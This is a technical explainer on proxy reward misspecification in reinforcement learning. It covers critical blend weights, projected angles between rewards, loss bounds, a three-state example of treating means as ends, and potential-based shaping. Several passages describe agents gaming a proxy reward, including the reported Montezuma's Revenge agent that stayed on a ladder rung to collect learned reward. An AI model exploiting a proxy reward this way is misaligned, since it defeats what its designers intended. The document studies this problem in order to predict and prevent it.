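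The test has to include states that the policy never visits. Suppose again that moving to the checkpoint earns a proxy reward of 0.5 instead of 2. Moving then has advantages (−1, 0.5) relative to Direct, so if we tested only visited states, Direct would appear optimal until ρ = 2, or w = 2/3. The full sweep first switches the unvisited checkpoint from leaving to staying, at w = 1/2. After that switch, moving has advantages (−10, 9.5), so Direct actually stops being optimal at ρ = 20/19, or w = 20/39.

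A solver for ordinary one-reward problems is enough to find the critical weights without computing advantages. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) describes the Eisner–Severance method, which several groups discovered independently. The method solves the problem at both ends of the weight range, then calculates the weight at which the two resulting policies have the same combined return. If neither policy is optimal at that weight, it repeats the procedure on both sides.

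For the robot, solving at the two ends of the range gives Direct and Linger, whose lines cross at w = 10/21. Solving at that weight gives Detour. Detour's line crosses the other two at 1/3 and 1/2, and solving at those weights finds nothing better, so the method takes five solver runs in total. If B policies are needed to cover the range, it takes between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 runs. The extra runs can occur when the solver returns a policy that is optimal only at a single weight, such as a mixture of two tied policies. The method assumes that the solver is exact, so it needs changes when training is noisy or evaluations are scarce.

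### Why one state changes at a time

Each round of the sweep changes one action in one state, which fits Li and colleagues' theorem about neighbours on the Pareto front.

The proof uses mixtures of two deterministic policies, which follow the first policy with probability α in every state and the second otherwise. As α goes from 0 to 1, the returns of these mixtures trace a straight line if the two policies differ in only one state and, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, a curve if they differ in more. Every point on an edge of the set of achievable returns comes from mixing the policies at the edge's two ends in this way. Edges are straight, so those two policies can differ in only one state.

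"Almost all" means that exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. In the robot example, this would happen if the checkpoint reward were exactly 1. Direct, Detour and Linger would then have returns (10, 0), (9, 1) and (0, 10), which lie on a line, and both of the robot's decisions would change at w = 1/2. A reward of 0.99 or 1.01 separates the two changes. But designers tend to choose round numbers and symmetrical maps, so such coincidences may be more common in practice than the theorem suggests.

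The theorem also assumes that the process can start in any state. Without this assumption, the one-state rule can fail, depending on which actions we assign to unvisited states. For example, Direct and Linger are neighbours on the front when the checkpoint reward is 0.5. Direct never visits the checkpoint, but we still have to assign it an action there. The two policies differ in one state if that action is "stay", and in two if it is "leave".

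Luo and Pappas prove the one-state result for long-run average costs using a different method. They assume finite sets of states and actions, and that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states (the "unichain" condition). Their proof uses the occupancy polytope rather than the returns. Neighbouring corners of a polytope share all but one of the constraints that fix their position, so the policies at those corners can differ in only one state. Their result doesn't need the qualifier "almost", because the coincidences that require it arise only when we reduce each occupancy measure to its returns.

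The result turns a global search into a local one. With 8 states and 7 actions there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 8 × 6 = 48 neighbours that differ from it in one state. Li and colleagues solve one single-reward problem to find a first policy on the front. They evaluate its neighbours, discard any that are worse than another neighbour on every reward, and use the rest to find the adjoining parts of the front. They repeat this from each new policy.

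For two rewards, this search finds the same next policy as the ratio test. When π′ differs from π in a single state, the identity for J(π′) − J(π) has only one non-zero term, so the true return lost per unit of proxy return gained is exactly −A_true / A_proxy. This lets us compare all 48 neighbours after evaluating only the current policy. With three or more rewards, there is no single order in which to visit the policies, so a search needs more geometry.

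Li and colleagues compare their search with optimistic linear support, an established method that solves a complete one-reward problem for each policy it finds. Their search replaces most of that work with policy evaluations, which take much less computation. In tests with three rewards, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, it found every face of the front. These problems are tiny, but comparing all deterministic policies was already becoming impractical.

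### Methods that keep every weight at once

The sweep follows one policy at a time. Other methods store, for each state, everything that is optimal at some weight, and update it all together.

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, do this by extending value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each action and passes back the largest. Their version keeps a set of points, with one coordinate per reward, and passes back the corners of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them:

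Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · hull( all points in Q(s′, a′), over all a′ ) ].

For the robot, the set at the checkpoint converges to (10, 0) for leaving and (0, 10) for staying forever. Staying once and then leaving gives (9, 1), which isn't a corner because it lies on the line between the other two. At Start, delivering directly gives (10, 0). Moving gives (0, 2) plus 0.9 times each checkpoint point, which makes (9, 2) and (0, 11). These three points are the returns of Direct, Detour and Linger, all found in one calculation.

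Barrett and Narayanan point out that the stored sets also let an observer infer an agent's weights from its behaviour. Someone who sees an optimal robot take the detour can conclude only that w is between 1/3 and 1/2.

Averaging over possible next states takes the most computation. If an action can lead to two states with ten points each, a straightforward calculation forms all 100 sums and then discards most of them. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid this when there are two rewards by storing the weights at which each value function changes slope. A weighted average of two such functions can change slope only where one of them does, so there are about 20 weights to store instead of 100 sums to check. A binary search through the stored weights then finds the best action for a new weight.

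The same paper extends the method to patient data, where a state is a set of measurements and there are too many possible states to list in a table. The method therefore estimates values with linear regression. The regression targets are piecewise linear in the weight, so the method only has to run the regression at each bend and interpolate between bends.

Lizotte and colleagues applied this to an 18-month trial of schizophrenia drugs. One reward measured symptom control and the other how well the patient avoided a high body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain. For the first treatment, olanzapine came out best when only symptoms counted, and ziprasidone when only body mass index counted. Among patients whose first drug had failed to control their symptoms, clozapine came out best unless avoiding weight gain mattered a great deal. The critical weights depended on how severe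 the symptoms were.

In the analysis of first treatments, quetiapine and perphenazine were not the best choice for any patient at any weight. When quality of life was added as a third reward, no drug was ruled out for every patient. Whether a policy is ever optimal therefore depends on which rewards are in the blend. The analysis also did not correct for bias from missing data or report any measure of uncertainty, so its critical weights are only estimates.

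Lizotte and colleagues suggest that when a patient's preference is close to a critical weight, doctor and patient can decide on lesser considerations such as cost or dosing schedule, because the treatments perform about equally well. This makes sense when the blend expresses what the patient wants, but it would be bad advice for the robot's designer, who cares only about the true reward. At w = 1/2, Detour and Linger have the same blended return, but only Detour delivers the parcel.

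### How many switches there can be

Every method above takes longer when there are more critical weights. Barrett and Narayanan give |A|^|S|, the total number of deterministic policies, as the worst case for how many policies are optimal at some weight. Much more is known about problems without randomness.

Suppose that every action has a deterministic outcome and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. A deterministic policy follows a single path, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. If we set each edge's length to the negative of its reward, the best policy is the shortest path through a graph whose edge lengths change linearly with ρ. This also works with discounting if each state includes the time step, because a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. Finding the critical weights is then a "parametric shortest path problem".

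In a graph with n vertices, the shortest path between two points can change n^Θ(log n) times in the worst case, where the exponent is proportional to log n. This number grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2019) credits the upper bound to Gusfield and the lower bound to Carstensen, with a simpler proof of the lower bound by Mulmuley and Shah. *Two-Phase Algorithms for the Parametric Shortest Path Problem* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2010) notes that Carstensen's example uses only positive coefficients and a parameter that runs from 0 to infinity. The weight ρ has the same range, so the example carries over to blended rewards.

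The upper bound uses the fact that a path, once replaced, never becomes optimal again. This also holds for each part of a path between two fixed vertices. Suppose a graph has several layers of n vertices each, and every path goes through one vertex per layer. Let f be the largest number of shortest paths that a graph with about half as many layers can have as ρ rises. For each of the n possible vertices in the middle layer, each half of the path takes at most f forms. Neither half can return to an earlier form, so there are at most 2f combinations of the two rather than f². The whole graph therefore has at most 2n · f shortest paths. Doubling the number of layers multiplies the bound by 2n, and reaching n layers takes about log n doublings, so the bound is n^O(log n).

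The proof of the lower bound also builds a graph in stages. Each stage combines copies of the previous graph, which multiplies the number of vertices by a constant and the number of shortest paths by n. After about log n stages, the graph has polynomially many vertices but n^Ω(log n) different shortest paths.

The number of changes can grow faster than any polynomial even in planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan proved this, disproving a 2009 conjecture by Nikolova. They drew the parts of the earlier construction where edges cross with straight lines, placed a new vertex at every crossing, and chose edge lengths that make any path that turns off at a crossing too long to be optimal. The same lower bound holds for grids, so the number of critical weights can grow this fast even for a robot that moves between squares on a floor.

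Linear programs in general can have even more critical weights. Nemesch and colleagues cite a construction by Murty with n variables and n/2 constraints that needs 2^(n/2) different solutions to cover every value of the parameter. Geometrically, a cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and its faces can be tilted so that every corner lies on the outline of its two-dimensional shadow. The optimum then moves through all the corners as the weight changes. But the occupancy polytopes of MDPs are a special kind, so Murty's result doesn't by itself show that an MDP with two rewards can have exponentially many critical weights.

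Approximation can avoid these large numbers. Nemesch and colleagues describe a variant of the Eisner–Severance method that finds a set of solutions within a chosen percentage of the optimum at every parameter value, using only polynomially many runs of the solver. Such a set is less useful for predicting harm. For the robot, the better of Direct and Linger is within 7.6% of the best blended return at every weight. But someone using only these two policies would conclude that the true return falls from 10 to 0 at w = 10/21, when it actually falls to 9 at w = 1/3 and to 0 at w = 1/2.

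### Why a sparse reward limits the number

The worst cases occur only when the rewards take many different values. Each switch that changes the returns lowers the true return and raises the proxy return, so there are fewer such switches than there are values that either return can take.

A sparse true reward can make this number very small. Suppose nothing is random, the starting state is fixed, and the only true reward is 10 for success, which ends the episode. A deterministic policy that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever, so it succeeds within |S| steps or not at all. Its true return is therefore 0 or one of the values 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. This gives at most |S| + 1 values and so at most |S| switches. The robot has two states and two switches, so it reaches this bound. The bound fails when transitions are random, because policies can then succeed with many different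 probabilities.

The same argument works for a proxy that gives a fixed, undiscounted bonus for some steps and nothing for others. This corresponds to a special case, studied by Karp and Orlin and described by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which the parameter shortens some edges by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. In a graph with n vertices, a path that never repeats a vertex has at most n − 1 edges, so the number of bonuses on the shortest path can rise at most n − 1 times as the weight increases. Across all destinations from one starting point, there are at most about n² different sets of shortest paths.

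### How policies share the range in practice

Measured numbers are much smaller than the worst cases, although they come from small benchmarks. Barrett and Narayanan tested a grid in which an agent gathers two resources and can lose them to enemies. Only six policies were optimal across all non-negative weights on the three rewards.

*Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, Vrije Universiteit Brussel) examines how much of the weight range each policy is optimal for. In one task, a submarine searches a grid of 10 by 11 squares for ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. The two rewards are the value of the treasure and the time taken to reach it. With four moves in each square, there are up to 4¹¹⁰ deterministic policies, but ten are enough to cover every weight. That number is partly by design, since the task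 has ten treasures and the researchers chose their values so that each would be optimal at some weight.

One of those ten policies is optimal over a large part of the range, and the others share what remains. Random sampling of weights found only eight of the ten on average after 1,000 training runs. A search that repeatedly halved any interval with different policies at its ends found all ten in fewer than 100 runs. With an exact solver, the Eisner–Severance method would need between 19 and 28 runs, because it calculates where lines cross instead of narrowing intervals by halving.

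Adding a third reward, which penalises depth, made the imbalance more extreme, with a single policy optimal in 95% of the weight space. Van Moffaert and colleagues tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.001, about half a million, and still found only seven of the ten policies.

Some of this imbalance may come from the units of the rewards. Li and colleagues warn that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the blend even when its weight is small, and in the submarine task most treasure values are far larger than the travel times. In the robot example, multiplying the proxy rewards by 10 leaves the policies and their order unchanged but lowers the critical weights from 1/3 and 1/2 to 1/21 and 1/11. Linger is then optimal over 91% of the range of w, up from 50%. A designer who tests w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would miss Detour and see the true return drop straight from 10 to 0.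 The weight ratios ρ also shrink, from 1/2 and 1 to 1/20 and 1/10, but the second is still twice the first, so a search that multiplies ρ by a fixed factor at each step is less sensitive to the choice of units.

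## How does the angle between the rewards decide when true return starts to fall?

The ratio test requires both rewards in full and a model of the environment. Designers often know less, and may have only a rough idea of how similar the proxy is to the true reward. We can measure this similarity by treating the two rewards as vectors and finding the angle between them. The angle helps predict the first harmful weight, but we must first remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the choice of policy. We also need to know the lengths of the two vectors and the shape of the occupancy polytope.

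### Removing what no policy can affect

The robot's true reward is (10, 0, 10, 0) and its proxy reward is (0, 2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the angle between them is 90°, which suggests that the two rewards are unrelated.

This angle is misleading. Suppose we add 100 to the rewards for delivering directly and for moving, in both vectors. The robot takes exactly one of these actions exactly once, so every policy's true return and proxy return rise by 100. No critical weight changes, but the angle between the vectors drops from 90° to 5°. The distance between two rewards is also unreliable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a tiny reward and its negative are very close together, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

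To find the parts that don't matter, we write the flow constraints as Aη = μ, where the matrix A has one row per state. For the robot, the rows are

(1, 1, 0, 0)
(0, −0.9, 1, 0.1)

and μ = (1, 0). The first row is the kind of reward we just added. The second, used as a reward, would charge 0.9 for moving, then pay 1 for leaving the checkpoint and 0.1 for each step of staying. With discounting, the payments exactly cancel the charge, whatever the robot does.

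The same is true of any combination of the rows, Aᵀy. Its return is (Aᵀy) · η = y · (Aη) = y · μ, which doesn't depend on the policy. (Potential-based shaping adds rewards of this kind.) We can therefore split any reward into a combination of rows and a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them. The remainder R − Aᵀy is perpendicular to the rows when A(R − Aᵀy) = 0, which gives y = (AAᵀ)⁻¹AR. The remainder is then MR, where

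M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

The inverse exists because the flow constraints are independent, as *SURF* (2026) also proves.

The projected angle θ is the angle between MR_true and MR_proxy:

cos θ = (MR_true · MR_proxy) / (‖MR_true‖ ‖MR_proxy‖).

For the robot, MR_true is about (0.39, −0.39, −0.25, −1.02) and MR_proxy is about (−0.75, 0.75, 0.57, 1.06). The signs are opposite in all four entries, and θ is about 162°. The two rewards are nearly opposed because the proxy rewards the robot for moving and staying, both of which delay delivery.

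The projection also shows how little of the true reward concerns the robot's choices. R_true has a length of 14.1, but MR_true has a length of only 1.19. Most of the rest adds 9.61 to every policy's true return. The proxy's length falls much less, from 2.24 to 1.60. The effective part of the true reward is therefore shorter than that of the proxy, although a designer who compared the true reward of 10 with the proxy rewards of 1 and 2 would think that the true reward dominated.

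Karwowski and colleagues use this angle to measure how far a proxy is from the true reward, and show that the angle is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable. Without this assumption, MR can include rewards in states that the robot never enters, and those rewards change the angle without affecting any policy's return.

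### From an angle to a critical weight

As the blend weight w rises, MR_w turns from the direction of MR_true to that of MR_proxy, within the plane that contains both. Suppose that a single corner of the polytope is optimal for the true reward, and that MR_w leaves this corner's normal cone after turning through an angle φ. The first harmful switch then occurs at the weight ratio ρ* for which

MR_true + ρ* MR_proxy

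points along the edge of the cone. MR_true is at an angle φ on one side of this direction, and MR_proxy is at an angle θ − φ on the other side. Their sideways parts have to cancel, so

‖MR_true‖ sin φ = ρ* ‖MR_proxy‖ sin(θ − φ),

which gives

ρ* = ‖MR_true‖ sin φ / (‖MR_proxy‖ sin(θ − φ)).

If θ is below φ, the blend never reaches the edge of the cone, and no proxy weight lowers the true return.

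The angle φ depends on the polytope. For the robot, the cone of Direct meets the cone of Detour where the two policies have the same return. The edge between these two corners has a length of 1.68, and moving along it lowers the true return by 1. If MR_true pointed straight back along this edge, the loss would be 1.19 × 1.68, or 1.99. The sine of φ is the ratio of the two, 1 / 1.99, so φ is about 30°. The formula then gives

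ρ* = (1.19 × sin 30.1°) / (1.60 × sin 131.6°) = 0.5,

or w* = 1/3, as before.

Some other proxies for the same robot show what the angle can and cannot predict.

| Proxy reward (direct, move, leave, stay) | Angle as written | Projected angle | Length of MR_proxy | First harmful weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 90° | 162° | 1.60 | 1/3 |
| (6, 0.8, 6, 0.4) | 6° | 62° | 0.23 | 5/6 |
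| (7, 0.6, 7, 0.3) | 4° | 22° | 0.41 | none |
| (10, 0, 0, 1) | 45° | 66° | 6.00 | none |

The second and third proxies are blends of the true reward and the original proxy, which makes up 40% of the second and 30% of the third. If the second proxy has weight w, the original proxy makes up 0.4w of the total, which reaches the old threshold of 1/3 at w = 5/6. With the third, the original proxy's share never reaches the threshold, because it is only 0.3 even at w = 1. As written, these two proxies look almost identical to each other and to the true reward, but the second's projected angle of 62° is above the robot's φ of 30°, while the third's, 22°, is below it.

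The fourth proxy gives 10 for direct delivery and 1 for each step of staying. Its projected angle is slightly larger than the second proxy's, but it never causes a switch. As its weight rises, the blend turns the other way, towards the cone of Linger. In that direction, the cone of Direct extends for 67° instead of 30°. The angle between two rewards doesn't show which way the blend will turn, so the only limit that is safe in every direction is the smallest one, which is 30° for the robot.

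The weight at which a proxy becomes harmful depends on its scale as well as its angle. Multiplying the second proxy by 10 leaves its angle at 62° but lowers ρ* from 5 to 0.5 and w* from 5/6 to 1/3, the same threshold as for the original proxy at 162°.

A larger angle doesn't always make the first switch happen at a lower proxy weight. For a fixed length of MR_proxy, the threshold is lowest when θ − φ is 90°, which for the robot means a projected angle of 120°, and it rises again beyond that. A proxy that directly opposes the true reward shortens the blend without turning it until the proxy outweighs the true reward. The blend then points the opposite way, and its optimal policy is the worst possible one for true return.

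### How much the number depends on the coordinates

Skalse and colleagues also describe another way to remove the parts of a reward that don't matter, which is easier to apply in large environments. It replaces each action's reward with that action's advantage under a fixed policy, which can be any policy. Under the policy where the robot delivers directly, and would leave the checkpoint if it were there, the true reward becomes (0, −1, 0, −1) and the proxy becomes (0, 2, 0, 1). These are the advantages from the ratio test, and the angle between the two vectors is again 162°.

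The other angles do change. The proxy at 62° is now at 90°, the one at 22° is now at 31°, and the edge of Direct's cone moves from 30° to 45°. The sine formula still gives the same ρ* if we measure all its angles and lengths in the new coordinates. So a projected angle is informative only if we compare it with a φ measured in the same way.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well measures of this kind predict the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated decision processes with 32 states and 4 actions. The distance based on advantages had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores the environment's transitions. Using a different norm for the lengths and distances raised the correlation to 0.873. These measures are useful for comparing many proxies, but a correlation across random problems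 doesn't show where the threshold is in any one of them.

The distance is also hard to measure accurately in a large environment. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that ranks all policies in the same order. The correct distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was 0.90. They estimated 1.26 for a different reward that added a second target, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates were in the right order but too high, probably because the method adds up absolute values and so counts all noise as distance.

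### How much true return a given angle can cost

The sine formula gives the weight at which the first loss occurs, but not its size. We can bound the loss at any weight using ψ, the projected angle between the true reward and the blend R_w. This angle is 0 at w = 0 and θ at w = 1, and in between,

tan ψ = ρ ‖MR_proxy‖ sin θ / (‖MR_true‖ + ρ ‖MR_proxy‖ cos θ).

If the denominator is negative, ψ is between 90° and 180°.

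Let η* be the occupancy measure of the policy with the highest true return, and η_w that of the policy that is optimal for the blend. The loss in true return is MR_true · (η* − η_w). Multiplying the blend by a positive number c doesn't change its optimal policy, so cMR_w · (η* − η_w) is at most 0. Subtracting this term from the loss can only make it larger:

loss ≤ (MR_true − cMR_w) · (η* − η_w) ≤ ‖MR_true − cMR_w‖ ‖η* − η_w‖.

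We are free to choose c, so we choose the multiple of MR_w that is closest to MR_true. When ψ is at most 90°, the distance between them is ‖MR_true‖ sin ψ. The distance between two occupancy measures is at most the diameter of the polytope, so

loss ≤ ‖MR_true‖ × diameter × sin ψ.

When ψ is above 90°, the best choice is to let c shrink to 0, which leaves ‖MR_true‖ times the diameter, a value that no longer depends on ψ.

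Hidajat uses a similar argument to bound how much return is lost by keeping an old policy after the reward has changed. The bound is the size of the change times the distance between the old and new optimal policies. The advantage of using an angle instead is that just rescaling the reward doesn't count as a change.

The robot's polytope has a diameter of 9.11, the distance from Direct to Linger, so the bound on the loss is 10.8 × sin ψ. Just above w = 1/3, ψ is 30° and the bound is 5.4, but the actual loss is only 1. The bound is loose because the robot has only moved to Detour, a distance of 1.68. Using that distance instead of the diameter gives a bound of exactly 1. ψ passes 90° at a weight of about 0.44 and reaches 123° by w = 1/2. The best remaining bound is then 10.8, and the actual loss just above w = 1/2 is 10.

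In larger problems, we usually can't compute the diameter, but Karwowski and colleagues note that it is at most 2 / (1 − γ), which is 20 for the robot. Since occupancy measures have no negative entries, we can lower this limit to √2 / (1 − γ), or about 14. Both limits grow quickly as the discount approaches 1, so for long tasks the resulting bound on the loss may exceed any possible loss.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result of the same kind. For any two policies such that the proxy doesn't prefer the first, choosing the second costs at most

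U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × distance between the rewards,

where the constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. Whenever the distance is not 0, there are two policies for which the loss is at least this large.

The lower bound is consistent with the proxy at 22°, which never lowers the robot's true return, because the two policies in the bound don't have to be optimal. Under this proxy, Detour has a proxy return of 6.9, while a policy that chooses Direct 95% of the time and Linger otherwise has 6.8. Their true returns are in the opposite order, with 9 for Detour and 9.5 for the mixture. Direct is still the best policy under both rewards. An angle above 0 guarantees that the two rewards rank some policies differently, but a harmful switch only occurs if they differ on which policy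 is best.

### A guarantee for unknown true rewards

So far we have measured the angle between two known rewards. Karwowski and colleagues consider a designer who knows only the proxy and an upper limit θ on its projected angle to the true reward. Their Theorem 1 states exactly when this designer can trust the proxy's comparison of two policies.

Let A and B be two policies with occupancy measures η_A and η_B. There is a possible true reward within θ of the proxy that ranks A above B if and only if

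(proxy return of B − proxy return of A) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ × ‖MR_proxy‖.

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance through the polytope. When this gain is large enough, B is at least as good as A under every possible true reward.

To prove this, let d = η_B − η_A and let α be the angle between MR_proxy and d. The left-hand side equals ‖MR_proxy‖ cos α, so the condition is cos α < sin θ, which means α > 90° − θ. Policy A has a higher return than B under a reward when the angle between that reward and d is more than 90°. We can rotate MR_proxy away from d by at most θ, so the largest angle we can reach is α + θ, which is more than 90° exactly when the condition holds.

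Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°, because past 90° sin θ falls while the set of possible true rewards keeps growing. At 180° the true reward could be anything, including the exact opposite of the proxy, yet the condition would imply that no true reward could disagree with the proxy about B. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the robot's original proxy, which is at 162°.

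The guarantee does apply to the proxy at 22°, whose returns are 7 for Direct, 6.9 for Detour and 3.3 for Linger. Direct is better than Linger under every true reward within 89° of the proxy, because the gain from Linger to Direct is large for the distance between them. The gain from Detour to Direct is only 0.1, so Direct is guaranteed to be better than Detour only for true rewards within about 8°. A designer who knows only that the true reward is within 22° therefore can't rule out that Detour is better, although it is worse under the robot's actual true reward.

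The projected angle is symmetric, so we can also swap the two rewards' roles and start from a known true reward. The theorem then gives the angle at which some proxy could rank Detour above Direct, which is the 30° we found from the cone.

The theorem doesn't give a critical weight, because it concerns a single proxy reward, not a blend. To apply it to a blend, the designer has to know how the angle ψ changes with w, and that relationship depends on the lengths of both vectors. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, or the probability that the actual true reward is one of those that disagree. Karwowski and colleagues use it to decide when to stop training, for which they need a worst-case guarantee.

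### A tiny angle with the worst outcome

For the robot, a proxy within 30° of the true reward is always safe, but no angle is safe in every environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example.

The environment has three states: a common state with a true reward of 0 per step, an instrumental goal with −1 and a terminal goal with M, where M is large. In the common state, the action "move" leads to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise has no effect. At the instrumental goal, "move" leads to the terminal goal and "stay" keeps the agent there. The terminal goal always leads back to the common state.

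The score is the undiscounted average reward per step over an unlimited time. The best policy always moves. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the agent spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and then one in each goal. It earns 19 over these 17 steps, so its average is 19/17, or about 1.12. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

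Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that partly confuses a state's reward with its value. The value of a state measures how much the agent can expect to earn from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. The proxy is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of confusion. This is a blend with β as its weight and value as the dense reward. It could easily arise in practice, because designers often reward useful intermediate steps to speed up learning.

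If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal goal has a value of 18.88, because the agent earns 20 there but uses one step that would earn 1.12 on average. The instrumental goal has a value of 16.76, because the agent needs one more step to reach the terminal goal, and that step lowers the value by 1 plus another 1.12. The proxy reward is therefore −1 + 17.76β at the instrumental goal and 20 − 1.12β at the terminal goal.

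An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns the first of these amounts at every step. An agent that always moves earns both once every 17 steps, for an average of 1.12 + 0.98β. The two are equal when

−1 + 17.76β = 1.12 + 0.98β,

which gives β ≈ 0.126. Above this level the optimal policy for the proxy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, and the average true reward drops from 1.12 to −1. At the critical point, the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is just 1.24, compared with 19.86 for the terminal goal. It wins because the agent can collect it at every step.

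The projected angle between the true reward and the proxy is only 5.6° at this point. The angle is measured in the space of state distributions, where projecting a reward means subtracting its average over the three states. Even pure value, with β = 1, is 57° from the true reward, which is less than the 62° at which the delivery robot lost one point out of ten.

For general M and ε, the same calculation gives

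β* = (1 + ε + εM) / (1 + ε + K(1 + ε + ε²)), where K = (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it approaches 0 as the terminal goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach.

| M | ε | Critical β | Projected angle at the switch | Average true reward before | Average true reward after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1/15 | 12.6% | 5.6° | 1.12 | −1 |
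| 200 | 1/150 | 1.2% | 0.58° | 1.31 | −1 |
| 2,000 | 1/1,500 | 0.12% | 0.058° | 1.33 | −1 |

Both changes are necessary. If M stays at 20 while ε shrinks, the threshold falls only to 1/20. If ε stays at 1/15 while M grows, the threshold settles near 7%.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, some values of M and ε give the proxy's optimal policy an average true reward of −1. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², which is 90,000 for a confusion of 1%. The exact formula shows that M = 300 and ε = 1/300 are enough for that confusion.

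The cause is the shape of the polytope. Each policy has a long-run distribution over the three states, and these distributions form a triangle. Its corners are the policies that stay in the common state, stay at the instrumental goal or always move. Because no policy can visit the terminal goal often, the third corner is barely above the line between the other two. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the terminal goal. The optimum changes when the reward is perpendicular to the top edge of the triangle, and that edge is almost horizontal, so a slight tilt of the reward is enough to change the optimum.

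This doesn't contradict the loss bound. With M = 20, the projected true reward has a length of 16.8 and the triangle has a diameter of 1.41, so the bound at an angle of 5.6° is 2.3. The actual loss is 2.1. The bound is this large because the true reward is very long compared with the returns that any policy can achieve. Its length times the diameter is 23.7, which is 11 times the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. That ratio is 1.08 for the delivery robot and almost 1,000 with M = 2,000. Skalse and colleagues' constant U also depends on the environment, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Knowing that the proxy is within 5° of the true reward is therefore not reassuring unless we also know something about the polytope.

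### How proxies come to contain value

Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from people can mix value into the reward even when the designer doesn't intend it. People compare pairs of short behaviours, and the algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that they prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward.

But people also think about what will happen next. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the example of a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. Given two short paths that don't reach the treasure, people are likely to choose the one that gets closer, but under the algorithm's assumption they should be indifferent.

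Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge a single step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, the algorithm learns the value function, up to a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. In the three-state example, this corresponds to β = 1, and with ε = 1/15 the learned reward produces the worst possible policy for any M above 1.08. Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to be a mixture of reward and value when people judge longer behaviours.

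The theorem about slight confusion covers only these three states, so it is uncertain how often this happens outside the example. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect the danger to be greatest when an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can stay in valuable states whose own reward is well below average. The delivery robot meets both conditions, because a delivery ends the episode and the robot can stay at the checkpoint indefinitely.

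A similar pattern appeared in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it received learned reward for being close to the key.

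## When does proxy weight cost no true return?

The agent on the ladder kept collecting reward because it could hold a good position without penalty. A designer can avoid this by rewarding the agent for reaching a good position and subtracting that reward afterwards. A proxy built this way doesn't lower the true return at any weight below 1. Some other proxies are also harmless, either because the same policy is best under both the proxy and the true reward, or because at low weights the proxy only breaks ties between policies with equal true return.

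### Payments that cancel out

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, for example a guess at how close the state is to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a proxy that pays the discounted change in potential for each step from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based reward shaping. Over the first N steps, the discounted payments add up to

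[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and pays back the same amount when it takes its next step. Every potential in between cancels in this way, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

With finitely many states, the potential is bounded, so the first term shrinks to 0 as N grows. The second term depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return.

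Suppose the robot's checkpoint has a potential of 1, while Start and the delivered state have 0. Moving to the checkpoint then pays 0.9, leaving it costs 1, and each step of staying costs 0.1. The proxy returns are

Direct: 0
Detour: 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0
Linger: 0.9 + 9 × (−0.1) = 0.

Direct therefore remains the best policy at every weight below 1. At w = 1 the true reward disappears from the sum and all three policies tie.

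The vector (0, 0.9, −1, −0.1) is the second row of the robot's flow constraints with its sign reversed. In general, shaping with Φ gives Aᵀy with y = −Φ, which is a combination of the constraint rows, so the projection that defines the projected angle removes it completely. Conversely, if the agent can reach every state, any reward that adds the same constant to every policy's return comes from some potential.

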